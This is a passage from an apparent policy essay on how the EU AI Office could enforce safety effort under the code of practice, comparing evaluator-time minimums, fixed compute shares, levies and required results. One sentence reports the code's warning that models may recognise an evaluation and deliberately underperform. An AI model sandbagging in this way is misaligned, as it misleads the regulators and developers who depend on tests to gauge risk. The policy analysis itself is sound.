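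The AI Office probably has its best chance with a case about one narrow resource, such as evaluators' time. A developer that gave its evaluators five days would have to justify departing from the 20 business days in the code. The Office would find it much harder to prove that a developer's total safety effort was too small, because someone would have to estimate how far additional resources would have reduced the risk.

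### A fixed share of spending or a required result

With a fixed share, the regulator would not have to make that estimate. If the law required developers to use 20% of their research compute for safety, an inspector would only need to compare the compute used for safety with the total research compute. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, the requirement would grow with a developer's compute and apply to its rivals too. Safety researchers could plan long experiments without having to argue for chips every quarter. They could also use the share for research on controlling future systems, which Measure 8.2 does not clearly cover.

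The main objection is that developers can relabel their work. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of research compute, of which 60 serve only safety, 200 serve both safety and capabilities, and 740 serve only capabilities. Its safety share is 6% if it counts only the first group, but adding the mixed work raises the share to 26%, which satisfies a 20% rule without reallocating any compute. A regulator could exclude mixed work, but researchers would then have a reason to describe mixed projects as pure safety, and inspectors would need to understand each project well enough to challenge that description.

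Developers can waste even honestly labelled spending. The easiest way to use up a quota of compute is to run large experiments, whether or not anybody needs the results. If a new method halved the compute needed for a safety test, the developer would have to find a use for the other half, and might just run the test twice. A uniform share would also require the same effort from two developers with equal budgets, even if one had much more dangerous models. The code instead calls for effort in proportion to the risk.

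A levy could avoid the relabelling. Each developer would pay a percentage of its spending to a public fund, which would choose the research, as the Alignment Project does with developers' contributions in Britain. The funded researchers would still need developers' permission to study unreleased models.

The alternative is to require results, which the code does to some extent. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risks are. A developer has to do more if its model is more dangerous, but it can choose how to reduce the risk, so it has a reason to look for the cheapest method that works.

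However, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them in its framework, but it has an incentive to choose criteria that its next model will meet. Tests can also be misleading, and the code warns that models may recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform. No test can show whether a company has done enough work on controlling a system it plans to build in three years.

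For models already in use or close to release, I think it is better to require results and minimum resources for testing that an inspector can check, such as the 20 business days. For long-term research, spending may be the only thing a regulator can observe, despite the problems with labels. Requiring developers to report it under one common definition would be a safer first step than a quota, since they gain less by inflating a figure when no legal minimum depends on it. The Commission could try to collect these figures through its existing requests for information, though developers might object that it doesn't need them to check compliance with Article 55.
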